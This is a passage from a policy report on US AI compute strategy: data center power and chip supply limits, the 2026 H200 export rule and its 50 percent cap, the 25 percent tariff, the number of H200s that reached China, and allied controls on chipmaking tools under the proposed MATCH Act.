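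Local opposition is harder to overcome with money. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Simon Guevara, 2026) reports that average household electricity prices rose more than twice as fast as inflation in 2025, after years of roughly keeping pace with it. A report for Virginia's legislature found that data centers could add $37 to a typical household's monthly bill. ITIF's *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026) disputes that higher bills are inevitable and recommends easier grid connections for every kind of project. In Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma, which had welcomed data centers, some legislators have proposed bills to block new ones, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium. Phillips-Robins and colleagues doubt that the broadest of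 these efforts will pass. Even so, developers have moved fast mainly by choosing friendly states, and they will have fewer options if more states turn against them.

These obstacles all limit where chips can be installed and run. Removing any of them would not increase the world's supply of chips, and withholding chips from China does not remove these obstacles.

### What limits the chips

Unlike power, memory and advanced packaging limit the world's supply of finished AI chips, so chips that one buyer doesn't get can go to another. According to CNAS, this limited supply was the most common constraint by 2026.

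Microsoft's experience fits this, though it doesn't prove it. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, had said in an interview that the company's biggest issue was power. By July 2026, Microsoft was giving chips to its own Copilot assistant before its Azure cloud customers, according to *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* (Stanciuc, 2026). In October, the company's finance chief, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply. She also said that Microsoft had spent less than analysts expected because outside suppliers had delivered capacity late, according to *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026). That could mean missing chips or unfinished buildings, which are hard to tell apart from outside the company.

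The rent for an H100 rose in the spring of 2026, but that doesn't show whether chips or power are scarcer, because a shortage of either would raise the rent of a chip that is already installed and powered. How operators treat old chips is better evidence. Operators short of power would gain by replacing H100s with newer chips that do more computing per kilowatt, while operators short of new chips would keep their H100s running. A strong market for H100s several years after their release therefore suggests that chips are scarce, although long contracts could keep some H100s in use in either case.

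Tariffs on imported parts affect where chips go, though they do not create a shortage of either kind. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 20 percent tariff on servers assembled in Taiwan would cost a 100 MW American data center $172 million over its life, if suppliers passed on 60 percent of the tariff. That is less than 2 percent of the site's value, too little to stop a project. But the tariff makes the same server cheaper to install in Canada or Finland than in the United States, which works against the government's goal of building clusters at home. Uncertainty about tariffs has also lengthened the wait for transformers.

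### What a gigawatt holds

Newkirk and colleagues calculate that a data center with 100,000 H100s needs about 131 MW, including memory, networking, cooling and a small margin. At 1.31 kW per chip, a 1 GW site holds about 763,000 H100s. Newer chips do more work but draw more power. By December 2025, Stargate Abilene was running an estimated 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200s on a little over 200 MW, so a 1 GW site would hold at most 500,000 of them. At the 3.1 kW per chip in Humain's latest order, the same site would hold about 320,000 chips.

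If the GB200 site's grid connection comes a year late and the chips are already there, half a million of them will sit idle for that year. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100 MW site earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, so the gigawatt site would forgo up to $24 billion in revenue. In their model, though, a year's delay reduces the life cycle value of a 100 MW site by only $543 million, or about $5.4 billion for a site ten times the size. The loss is smaller because the company still gets its years of revenue, only later, and also pays for its chips later. Investors may therefore find the delay tolerable, but a country trying to stay ahead for the next two years cannot make up the lost computing afterward.

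Developers usually take delivery of chips near the end of construction, so if a site's power connection is late, the chips tend to go to another site instead of a warehouse. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect redirecting chips to become harder as companies sign long contracts with fixed delivery dates. At present, a power delay at one American site wastes chips only if every other site that could use them is also full or unfinished. If some of those sites are in Abu Dhabi or Johor, the delay moves American chips abroad.

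If the three million H200s that the Council on Foreign Relations warned about were withheld from China and used in the United States, they would need around 3.9 GW by the same arithmetic, because an H200 draws about as much power as an H100. The three largest American sites together use about 3.4 to 3.9 GW, including cooling. Nvidia would actually use the factory capacity to make newer chips for its American customers, which would change the figure somewhat. Either way, the United States would not have enough spare data center capacity for the extra chips. It would need several very large new sites, and builders would have to have started on them about two years earlier.

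Legislation that would give American buyers priority for chips helps only if those buyers have sites ready. They probably did in 2026, because the power they had sought since 2024 was coming online while supplies of memory and packaging lagged. Once new chip factories open, power could easily become the bottleneck again.

### RAND's forecast of January 2025

RAND's *How Much Power Will AI Systems Need?* (2025), the best-known estimate of AI's power needs, assumes that the supply of AI chips will keep growing exponentially and calculates how much power those chips would draw worldwide. It estimates that AI data centers could need 10 GW of additional capacity in 2025, 68 GW in total by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030. All the power plants in the United States can generate roughly 1,250 GW. RAND also estimated that the largest training runs might need as much as 1 GW at a single site in 2028 and 8 GW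 in 2030, according to TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*.

Later figures suggest that single sites have grown faster than RAND expected. No known campus had reached a gigawatt in early 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), but New Carlisle did so by November 2026, two years before RAND's date. A site of that size may serve many users at once, so this does not show that anyone has trained a single model on a gigawatt. For 2030, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects 9 GW for the leading system, close to RAND's 8. Both projections extend past growth, and the studies share authors, so their agreement adds little. According to the 2025 paper, permits and equipment will probably make 9 GW very difficult at one site, and companies may spread training runs over several.

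RAND's worldwide total of 327 GW for 2030 looks much too high. Epoch AI expects AI data centers to use more than 100 GW by then, which could be less than a third of RAND's figure. The International Energy Agency projects that data centers of every kind will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, TechRepublic reports, which is an average of 108 GW. RAND's figure is for capacity rather than consumption, but even at 70 percent use it would be about twice the agency's. For the United States, *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by Epoch AI and the power industry's research institute, EPRI, put AI's demand at 5 GW in 2025 and more than 50 GW by 2030, according to S&P Global.

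RAND's global figure of 327 GW assumes that chip supply keeps growing exponentially. Lower estimates allow for shortages of power, chips or money to slow that growth. The difference matters for policy. At the low end of RAND's 2026 estimate, reforms would free 92 GW of power in the United States. If the American industry needs 45 GW more by 2030, that would be enough even if other users took half. If the world needs 327 GW and the United States keeps its three-quarters share, the country would need about 245 GW, and only the most optimistic estimate of what reforms would free could cover it.

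### Carnegie's model and the case for allied sites

Phillips-Robins and colleagues write in *The Compute Coalition* that the United States cannot build the world's AI infrastructure alone, which is the opposite of the conclusion behind RAND's reforms. They support this partly with a financial model that estimates the value of a 100 MW data center full of GB200s in each of ten countries.

The model follows the site for twelve years and adds a value for what remains at the end. The owner replaces the chips every four years, keeps them busy 70 percent of the time and at first charges $10 an hour for each. Revenue is the same in every country, and the model discounts future money at about 6 percent a year after inflation. Each result averages two cases, one in which the owner runs gas generators until the grid connection arrives and one in which it simply waits. The American site is worth roughly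 $10 billion, and these changes would reduce that:

| Change to the American site | Loss of life cycle value |
|---|---|
| Opening 18 months late | $877 million |
| Opening a year late | $543 million |
| Electricity at twice the price | $441 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Opening three months late | $178 million |
| 20 percent tariff on servers, 60 percent passed on | $172 million |

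The ranking therefore depends mostly on speed. The United Arab Emirates comes first, with 22 months to first operation, and its site is worth 3.5 percent more than the American one in second place. South Korea needs 40 months and Germany 42. If American projects slipped by a year, the United States would fall to fifth, behind Finland, Canada and India as well. A short war that delayed building by six months would put the UAE 1.7 percent behind the United States, and a long war would put it 7.8 percent behind. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty about revenue. A 5 percent change in revenue moves a site's value by about 8.5 percent. That uncertainty mostly cancels out when countries are compared, as long as customers pay the same everywhere. Cloud prices were 23 percent higher in South Korea, so the model probably undervalues a site there.

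None of this shows how much the United States can build. The model values one site at a time, does not add up any country's total power, and seems to assume that the owner can buy chips whenever the building is ready, so it cannot be used to predict whether chips or power will run out first. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue qualitatively that the United States needs partners, citing the slow growth of the grid, local opposition, customers who need a data center nearby, and foreign laws that keep data within national borders. The last two would require sites abroad even if the United States had unlimited electricity. The first two are weaker grounds for saying it cannot build alone, because RAND's reforms could overcome a good part of them. The strategy of building at home while denying China chips requires the United States to host only enough of the world's compute to stay ahead, not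 all of it.

Allies would add electricity. The United States generated about 4,300 terawatt-hours in 2023 and China 9,500. The Gulf countries together produced just over 800, too little to close the gap. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that adding the large democratic allies and India would put the coalition well ahead of China. Canada has hydroelectric power, northern Europe has wind and cool air, and Australia has sun. Phillips-Robins and colleagues give no total for how much of this electricity is available for data centers. Most of the allies in the model also build more slowly than the United States.

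Allied sites, like the Gulf campuses, are thus most valuable when power limits American computing capacity more than chips do. If chips are the tighter limit, racks installed in Finland leave fewer for Ohio. The American government cannot know in 2026 which limit will be tighter in 2029, and data centers take years to prepare, so it has reason to keep the allied option open. Phillips-Robins and colleagues would do this through a new version of the AI Diffusion Rule that favors allies and that Washington negotiates with them rather than imposes.

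## The H200 decision and sales to China tied to American supply

In December 2025 the American government decided to allow sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip to China, after three years of trying to keep such sales small. Chips sold to Chinese companies such as Alibaba add to China's compute, whereas those that Microsoft installs in Finland still count toward the compute of the United States and its allies. In January 2026 BIS set the terms, which let a company sell China up to half as many H200s as it has sold in the United States. Sellers must show that American customers still have enough chips, a different kind of condition from the diffusion rule's requirement that data center operators keep a share of their compute in America.

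### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the 2023 limits. Its memory is fast enough to run trained models well, but it has too little processing power to train large ones cheaply. In April 2025 the US government began to require a license for it, which stopped sales. In July the government said it would grant licenses. According to AI Frontiers, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the reversal by calling the H20 Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip. The reversal had little effect. By December, according to the Institute for Progress paper *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), Washington had approved only limited quantities and Chinese regulators had banned imports of the H20.

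In November 2025, President Trump refused to let Nvidia sell China the B30A, a Blackwell chip with about half the power of the best one. On December 8, weeks after a summit with Xi Jinping, he announced a compromise that let approved Chinese customers buy the H200. That chip came out in 2024, belongs to the older Hopper generation, and has six to seven times the processing power of the H20. The administration reasoned that selling chips about 18 months behind the best would protect Nvidia's market share and preserve the American lead in hardware.

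Nvidia's marketing makes the H200 look much further behind than that, advertising Blackwell systems as 30 times better at running models. IFP attributes a factor of 2 to comparing Blackwell's four-bit arithmetic with the H200's eight-bit arithmetic. Another factor of 3.5 comes from a test that needs many chips working closely together, where the H200 does poorly because Nvidia now links it in groups of only eight. Comparing performance per dollar instead of per chip removes another factor of 2.5. Dividing 30 by all three leaves Blackwell about 1.7 times better per dollar.

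The factor of 3.5 is the least certain. Nvidia once marketed a way to link 256 Hopper chips but no longer seems to sell it, so Chinese buyers would have to recreate it. Experts told IFP that without it, running a typical large model costs 2.5 to 5 times as much on the H200 as on Blackwell. For training, IFP estimates that an H200 cluster costs about 50 percent more than an equally powerful Blackwell cluster, a premium that a company with state backing could pay.

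### What unlimited sales would do to the lead

IFP published its estimates the day before Trump's announcement, without knowing what limits the government would set. It compared the AI chips each country would get from 2026 production, excluding those already installed. To add up different chips, it converted them to equivalents of the B300, the top Blackwell model. Its nine scenarios differed mainly in how much China would buy and whether manufacturers could make the extra chips without cutting Blackwell production.

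To estimate Chinese demand, IFP reused the budgets from an earlier study of Blackwell exports. It assumed that the same money would buy 70 percent as much computing power when spent on H200s, that Beijing would add up to $15 billion in subsidies, and that China would keep smuggling some Blackwells. Each result comes in two versions, because only Blackwell can do four-bit arithmetic, and nobody knew how far American companies would learn to use it.

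| American compute relative to Chinese, 2026 production only | Eight-bit arithmetic | Four-bit arithmetic in full use |
|---|---|---|
| No exports and no smuggling | 21 to 1 | 49 to 1 |
| Unlimited H200 sales, mildest scenario | 4.0 to 1 | 6.7 to 1 |
| Unlimited H200 sales, most extreme scenario | 1.3 to 1 | 2.1 to 1 |

The ratios imply volumes. At 21 to 1, China gets about 48 B300-equivalents for every thousand that go to Americans. To reach 4 to 1 it needs 250, and an H200 does about 0.44 times the work of a B300 in eight-bit arithmetic, so it would have to buy roughly 460 H200s for every thousand B300s installed in America. For 1.3 to 1 it would have to buy about 1,640. (Smuggled Blackwells would make both numbers a little smaller.)

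Sales to China would reduce the ratio of American to Chinese computing power more if they came out of American supply. The H200 competes with Blackwell for TSMC's 4-nanometer production, advanced packaging and the same type of high-bandwidth memory. If every unit of computing power sold to China were one that Americans lost, exports equal to 41 percent of the original American total would bring the ratio down to 1.3 to 1. If manufacturers could make the extra chips without reducing American supply, exports would have to equal 72 percent of that total.

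These ratios are not comparable with the estimate of 10 to 1 for the whole stock of chips. Suppose Americans hold 10 million H100-equivalents and China holds 1 million, and the Americans add another 10 million in a year, doubling their stock. With no exports, China would add about half a million, and the ratio for the whole stock would widen to 13.5 to 1. It would narrow to 5.7 to 1 even in IFP's mildest scenario, and to 2.3 to 1 in the most extreme.

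The extreme scenarios depended on China's willingness to buy. IFP expected Chinese companies to order the H200 in volume, noting that Beijing had not restricted it. They did, reportedly ordering more than 2 million, but Beijing then intervened.

### The terms of January 2026

The *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on January 15. BIS now reviews applications to export certain chips to China and Macau case by case instead of presuming denial. The rule covers chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is within both limits, with a total processing performance of about 15,800 and bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. The B300 exceeds both.

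To get that review, the seller must certify that the exports will not delay any existing or new order from a customer in the United States. This applies to all of the seller's advanced chips, so a backlog of Blackwell orders counts against a sale of H200s. The seller must also certify that it will not fill Chinese orders using factory capacity that would otherwise make equal or better chips for American users, and that its total exports of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50 percent of what it has shipped to customers in the United States.

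In a shortage, the certification on orders could in principle have stopped every sale, but its wording weakens it. BIS takes "normal lead times" into account, and when the whole industry waits a year for chips, a year-long wait may seem normal. The certification also covers only orders, so it may miss small companies that don't place one because they know they won't get chips. The promise about factories is even harder to check, because it concerns what TSMC would have made without the Chinese order. BIS says it will routinely confirm what sellers certify, using any method it thinks appropriate.

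The rule protects only customers in the United States who will use the chips there, so it doesn't cover allied buyers. A seller can still truthfully sign the certification if supplying H200s to Shenzhen delays Blackwells for a German company or for Microsoft's site in Norway.

Other conditions deal with the buyer. Military and intelligence users must not get the chips or use them remotely. The seller must describe the buyer's physical security and customer screening, and list any customers in China and seven other countries who will rent the chips remotely. A buyer that runs a cloud service must also promise not to share the weights of models trained on the chips with anyone not named in the license unless BIS agrees. Read literally, that would stop Alibaba from publishing such a model for free download, as it often does with its models.

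An independent American laboratory must test every shipment in the United States before export, though it may test only a sample of the chips. The test confirms that the chips are no more powerful than the license allows, but it cannot show where they end up.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) left the presumption of denial in place for Chinese companies' sites in other countries. ByteDance could therefore get H200s more easily for a data center in China, beyond the reach of American inspectors, than for one in Malaysia. The stated purpose of the controls also changed greatly. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said the United States would keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips. BIS now wrote that its conditions were meant to keep China's advanced computing from exceeding America's capabilities or supply, which even a lead of 1.3 to 1 would satisfy.

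### The 25 percent tariff

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the rule only covers exports from the United States, so the chips have to cross the Pacific twice. The detour lets the laboratory test the chips and the government tax them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the arrangement with Beijing put a 25 percent tariff on the eligible chips when they enter the United States on their way to China. The January rule does not mention this tariff. The government probably collects the money on arrival because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

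The tariff on a $30,000 chip is $7,500. If Nvidia passes it on, the cost of China's training clusters would rise only modestly, by at most 18 percent, because servers account for about 71 percent of a cluster's cost in IFP's figures. If Nvidia absorbs it, the company keeps less of the revenue that is supposed to justify the sale.

The tariff does not help the domestic buildout, because the money goes to the Treasury rather than to power lines or chip factories. But it gives the government a financial interest in sales to China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes the route through America as a loophole that infuriated those who wanted to deny Chinese laboratories computing power.

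### Half of one product

The cap compares sales of a single product, so it does not guarantee a two-to-one American lead. In an example with the same starting point, America has 10 million H100-equivalents and China has 1 million. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because the two chips have the same processing power.

| H200s among America's 10 million | H200s China may buy | China's new total | Compute ratio |
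|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 500,000 | 1.5 million | 6.7 to 1 |
| 2 million | 1 million | 2 million | 5 to 1 |
| 4 million | 2 million | 3 million | 3.3 to 1 |

A seller could meet the cap exactly in each row, but the ratio falls by very different amounts. Each of the other chips within the technical limits also gets its own quota, so AMD could sell China half as many MI325X chips as it has sold at home, and Nvidia could apply to sell H100s on the same terms. If BIS raised the limits to cover every chip Americans use, China could buy 5 million, bringing its total to 6 million and the ratio to 1.7 to 1. The cap doesn't count the chips China makes, smuggles or rents.

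The quota also responds oddly to the American buildout. It counts all American shipments of a product since the first one, so an H200 that Meta bought in 2024 adds half a chip to China's quota in 2026, whether or not Meta still uses it. But if American companies install 10 million Blackwells next year, the H200 quota will not change. A chip that Nvidia designs only for China, as it did the H20, gets no quota because it has no American sales to count.

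According to AI Frontiers, the cap could allow as many as 2 million sales. That seems too high for the H200 alone. IFP estimates that about 3.6 million H100s, H200s and H800s were in use worldwide at the end of 2025. Even if all of them had been H200s in the United States, the cap would have been half that number, or 1.8 million.

### A target for the whole ratio

The AI Frontiers essay, published in April 2026, takes the administration's wish to sell chips as given and proposes a way to sell them without losing the lead. It would replace the cap on each product with a target ratio for total compute of about 8 or 9 to 1, a little below the current ratio. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, proposed a stricter version that would stop sales whenever the ratio drops below 10 to 1.

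In the example, America has 10 million H100-equivalents and China has 1 million. A target of 8.5 to 1 would let China have about 1.18 million, so it could buy about 180,000. Under Moolenaar's version it could buy none. If the American total doubled to 20 million while China made 500,000 on its own, China could buy about 850,000 under the 8.5 to 1 target and 500,000 under Moolenaar's.

A target like this would link the two halves of the strategy more closely than anything the government has adopted. Building more capacity in America would allow more chip exports to China, and a stalled buildout would end them. Chips made in China would count against its quota. But export controls would no longer widen America's lead in relative terms, because every 8.5 million H100-equivalents added in America would allow another million in China. The buildout could still increase the absolute gap between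 the two countries.

The essay would also allow only chips that match what Chinese companies can already make in quantity. This would rule out the H200, which has about 32 percent more processing power than Huawei's Ascend 910C. The aim is to let Nvidia compete with Huawei in China without giving Chinese developers the benefit of American progress.

Measurement is the main difficulty. The administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. If the disputed 600,000 were all 910Cs, they would equal about 450,000 H100s, more than twice the quota of 180,000 in the example. Moolenaar wants the intelligence agencies to produce an annual estimate, but AI Frontiers doubts they are suited to the task, and an error would affect a whole year of orders for chips that last several years. AI Frontiers suggests deciding in advance which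 mistake would be worse and setting the ratio accordingly. Given the fourfold disagreement, an official who followed that advice would choose a high ratio and approve few sales.

### First call for American buyers

Congress had considered a more direct way to give American buyers priority. The GAIN AI Act of 2025 would have required companies to offer advanced chips to American buyers, and to certify that they had no backlog of American orders, before selling the chips to China or another country under an arms embargo. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, sponsored the bill. Nvidia lobbied against it with the White House's support, and Congress left it out of that year's defense bill.

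About a month later, BIS put a similar idea into the January rule, but the rule relies on the seller's word that nobody is waiting for the chips, whereas the act would have given American buyers a chance to claim them. BIS can also rewrite the rule at any time, while only Congress could have changed the act once it became law.

Giving American buyers first call on chips is the clearest case of denying chips to China helping the American buildout, and in a shortage it costs the seller little. Without a shortage, the act has hardly any effect, because few American buyers would use their claim. Nvidia's fierce opposition is therefore somewhat hard to reconcile with its statements that American customers never wait because of China.

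Banks followed up in 2026 with the AI OVERWATCH Act, which restricts sales to China regardless of American supply. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported in July that he had gotten it into the Senate's version of the annual defense bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of that bill by mid-October.

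Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, removed the last obstacle on December 3 by endorsing a group of chip bills for the final package. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, notes that he had not backed them before. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, the negotiated version of the act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. It would also cover Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad. Two companion bills address chip tracking and chipmaking tools. As of December 4, Congress had not released the final text or voted on it.

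The act would still allow H200 sales, subject to those 30 days. As Faisal describes them, none of the three bills gives American buyers priority. If they pass, Congress will have put part of chip denial into law for at least 18 months, but only the BIS rule will tie sales to China to American supply.

### Nvidia's case for selling

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued for years that America should not give up the Chinese market. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding it would be "a disservice to our country." Nvidia's three main arguments are that sales to China take nothing from Americans, that the revenue pays for research, and that Chinese developers who use its chips stay on American software.

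Nvidia said during the GAIN AI debate that it never deprives American customers to serve others, and that the bill addressed a problem that did not exist. This claim was easier to believe in 2025, when many buyers were short of power, than in 2026, when they were short of chips. In March 2026, Nvidia moved TSMC capacity from the H200 to newer chips, which is evidence against the claim because the company would have had no reason to choose if the factories could have made both. The claim holds for H200s already in stock, though selling those still gave China more chips.

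Huang (2026) said in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his written testimony to the Senate on December 3, that America should always get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. That is close to the principle of the bill Nvidia had fought, and Banks told him at the hearing that the company had spent $5 million lobbying against it. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that Huang was by then back in his job after a brief absence in November.

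Nvidia's revenue from China has been small so far. It sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products there in the quarter that ended on October 25, about 1 percent of the more than $210 billion that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together put into infrastructure in roughly the same three months. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company still forecast no data center revenue from China when the first H200s shipped in August. Nvidia would not cut research over the loss of sales it had not counted on. The revenue argument is stronger for later years, when supply may catch up with demand and losing the Chinese market would be a real loss.

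The software argument is stronger. Developers who write for Nvidia's chips find it hard to switch, and IFP itself says that Chinese companies train their models overwhelmingly on American chips, partly because Huawei's software often fails and is hard to fix. But a developer does not need many chips to keep using Nvidia's software, so the argument supports modest sales much better than large ones. IFP adds that China is determined to build its own chip industry whatever America sells. Beijing can reserve part of the market for Huawei by decree, and Huawei cannot meet the remaining demand, so American chips would add to Chinese ones rather than replace them. In IFP's worst case, Chinese cloud companies would have enough Hopper chips to rent them out abroad and take customers from the American cloud companies that Washington's exports program promotes.

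In 2026 China protected its own chipmakers, as IFP had expected, but it did so by keeping out the chips that IFP had feared would arrive in large numbers.

### How many H200s reached China

By May 2026 Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Washington allowed each company to buy up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. If all ten had bought that many, they would have had a million H200s, and under the cap Americans would have needed to buy 2 million.

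*US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that very few H200s had reached China or Hong Kong. ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 each in August, according to *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). By early November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 each.

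Beijing was holding the rest back. The Information reported in July that officials had told companies they could buy limited quantities for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, and should run the finished models on Chinese chips where possible. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong while the government withheld approval for large imports. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so these chips would already count against the 50 percent cap.

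That stockpile is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $25,000 to $30,000 each, $2.4 billion buys 80,000 to 100,000 H200s, while 600,000 would cost at least $15 billion. The 600,000 figure came from two unnamed people who spoke to Reuters. They may have been wrong, or Nvidia may not yet have recorded most of those chips as sales to China. A total of 80,000 to 100,000 fits better with deliveries of 10,000 to each of several companies.

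If the 600,000 H200s exist, they are unused. At 1.31 kW each, they would need nearly 800 MW to run, about as much as Stargate Abilene was using in November. American companies lost supply only if the memory and factory time used to make them could have gone into Blackwells, which depends on when Nvidia had the H200s made.

On November 17 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) also reported the halt. American permission was still in force, so it was the Chinese government that limited China's supply of H200s for most of 2026. Chinese companies paid more as a result. By the end of October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times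 its price a year earlier, and some buyers were getting small numbers through intermediaries.

The largest Chinese order of the year was for Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics card. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of the cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion, nearly 15 times what Nvidia earned from licensed Hoppers in its best quarter. The card is less powerful than the H200 and complies with the export limits, so the H200 cap does not limit how many the three companies can buy.

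## Chipmaking tools, the allied countries that make them, and China's own chips

Beijing held back the H200, which left Chinese companies more dependent on chips from Chinese factories. Export licenses don't apply to chips that companies such as Huawei sell within China, so the United States can limit those chips only by restricting the machines used to make them. Many of the best machines come from the Netherlands and Japan.

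Blocking the sale of a chipmaking tool to China can reduce Chinese compute more than blocking the sale of a chip, because the tool would help make new chips every year it ran. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American controls keep out half a unit of compute a year and that Chinese factories make 0.2 units a year. If the factories can buy all the tools they want and double their output every year, their production matches the lost imports in about 16 months. If a shortage of tools holds their growth to 20 percent a year, it takes five years. Chip controls on their own may speed up that growth, because customers who can't buy from Nvidia become a captive market for Huawei and its manufacturer, SMIC. Tool controls work slowly, though, because factories keep the machines they already have, so much of the argument in 2026 was about repairs to those machines.

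### The machines that matter most

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines print with light at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, and only ASML sells them. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use longer wavelengths. The best of them, called immersion machines, use 193-nanometer light and keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. ASML makes most immersion machines, and Nikon, in Japan, makes the rest. A factory without EUV can still print very fine lines by printing one layer in several passes, which is how SMIC reached 7 nanometers. Each pass takes time and risks misalignment, which reduces the share of finished chips that work.

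Etching machines cut the printed pattern into the wafer, and deposition machines lay down thin films of material. Extra lithography passes require more etching and deposition. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) also requires more of both, because manufacturers etch thousands of vertical holes through each memory chip, fill them with metal and bond the chips into a stack. Lam Research, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron are the leading makers of these machines.

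China is much closer to replacing some types of foreign tools than others. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* rates Chinese etching and deposition tools at or near the level that advanced chips need, though they may work more slowly and China could not quickly build enough of them. It identifies no comparable substitute for ASML's lithography machines.

### How The Hague and Tokyo joined, and where they stopped

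The Dutch government has kept EUV machines from China since 2019, when the first Trump administration pressed it not to license a sale. The United States restricted a much wider range of tools in October 2022, but at first only for American companies, so Dutch and Japanese competitors could take their orders. After months of talks, the Netherlands and Japan agreed in January 2023 to add restrictions of their own. Japan began to require licenses for 23 kinds of equipment that July. The Netherlands did the same for its more advanced immersion DUV machines in September and added two older models a year later. Neither government named China in its rules, so both could present them as general security measures.

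Washington had leverage over these allies, since ASML's light sources come from its San Diego subsidiary, Cymer. It also offered them a reward when BIS extended its jurisdiction over foreign-made tools in December 2024, exempting exports from the Netherlands and Japan and leaving those governments to apply their own controls.

The three governments still treat repairs differently:

| Government | New machines for advanced Chinese factories | Servicing machines already there |
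|---|---|---|
| United States | License required since October 2022, normally refused | Forbidden to American companies |
| Netherlands | No EUV; license required for immersion DUV | Allowed |
| Japan | License required for 23 kinds of equipment | Allowed |

According to ChinaTalk, ASML and Tokyo Electron still service lithography, etching and deposition tools in Chinese factories known to make advanced chips. Goujon and colleagues pointed to this gap in early 2025.

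Both companies earn a lot in China. Tokyo Electron got roughly 40 percent of its revenue there in the year to March 2025. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts ASML's share at nearly a third in 2025. A Chinese technology report, 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), puts it at about 20 percent in 2026. Some of the earlier demand came from factories that stockpiled machines because they expected tighter rules, and those machines will need maintenance for years. ChinaTalk says that servicing tools in China brings in as much as 25 percent of some allied companies' income. That can hardly be true of ASML, since its sales and servicing in China together now bring in a smaller share than that.

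Japan has had its own reason to be cautious about restricting chipmaking tools. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Chinese officials had threatened severe economic retaliation if Japan further restricted tool sales and servicing, and that Toyota feared losing access to Chinese minerals. Joining American controls can therefore expose a country's industries outside chipmaking to retaliation.

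### The terms of the MATCH Act

Members of both parties in Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, in April 2026. It would give the allies a deadline to match American limits on tools and servicing. If they missed it, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their companies.

A March draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), called for allies to adopt an outright policy of denial. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes the bill as introduced, with a China-wide ban on DUV machines, restrictions on five named Chinese companies and a deadline of 150 days. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), the text put before the Foreign Affairs Committee on April 22, is softer. It calls for a presumption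 of denial, gives allies 240 days, and lets the Commerce Department extend that deadline once, by up to 60 days, for a government that is taking concrete steps.

The committee text has two layers of control. The first applies to all of China and covers "key chokepoint" equipment, meaning tools that no Chinese company makes in volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. Federal agencies would draw up the list, which would have to include everything the United States or an ally already licenses with a presumption of denial. The text also drops a technical parameter from the current American definition of controlled lithography machines, so more DUV models would be covered. The second layer applies to particular factories and covers almost any item, including parts. These factories include any in China that makes advanced chips, as well as those belonging to SMIC, the memory makers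 CXMT and YMTC, and every Chinese toolmaker. Companies would need a license to service machines there, and the text defines servicing broadly enough to include remote software updates and training.

Including Chinese toolmakers matters because one of the main objections to tool controls is that they create business for them. The committee text would make it harder for those companies to buy the foreign lasers, optics and valves that go into their machines.

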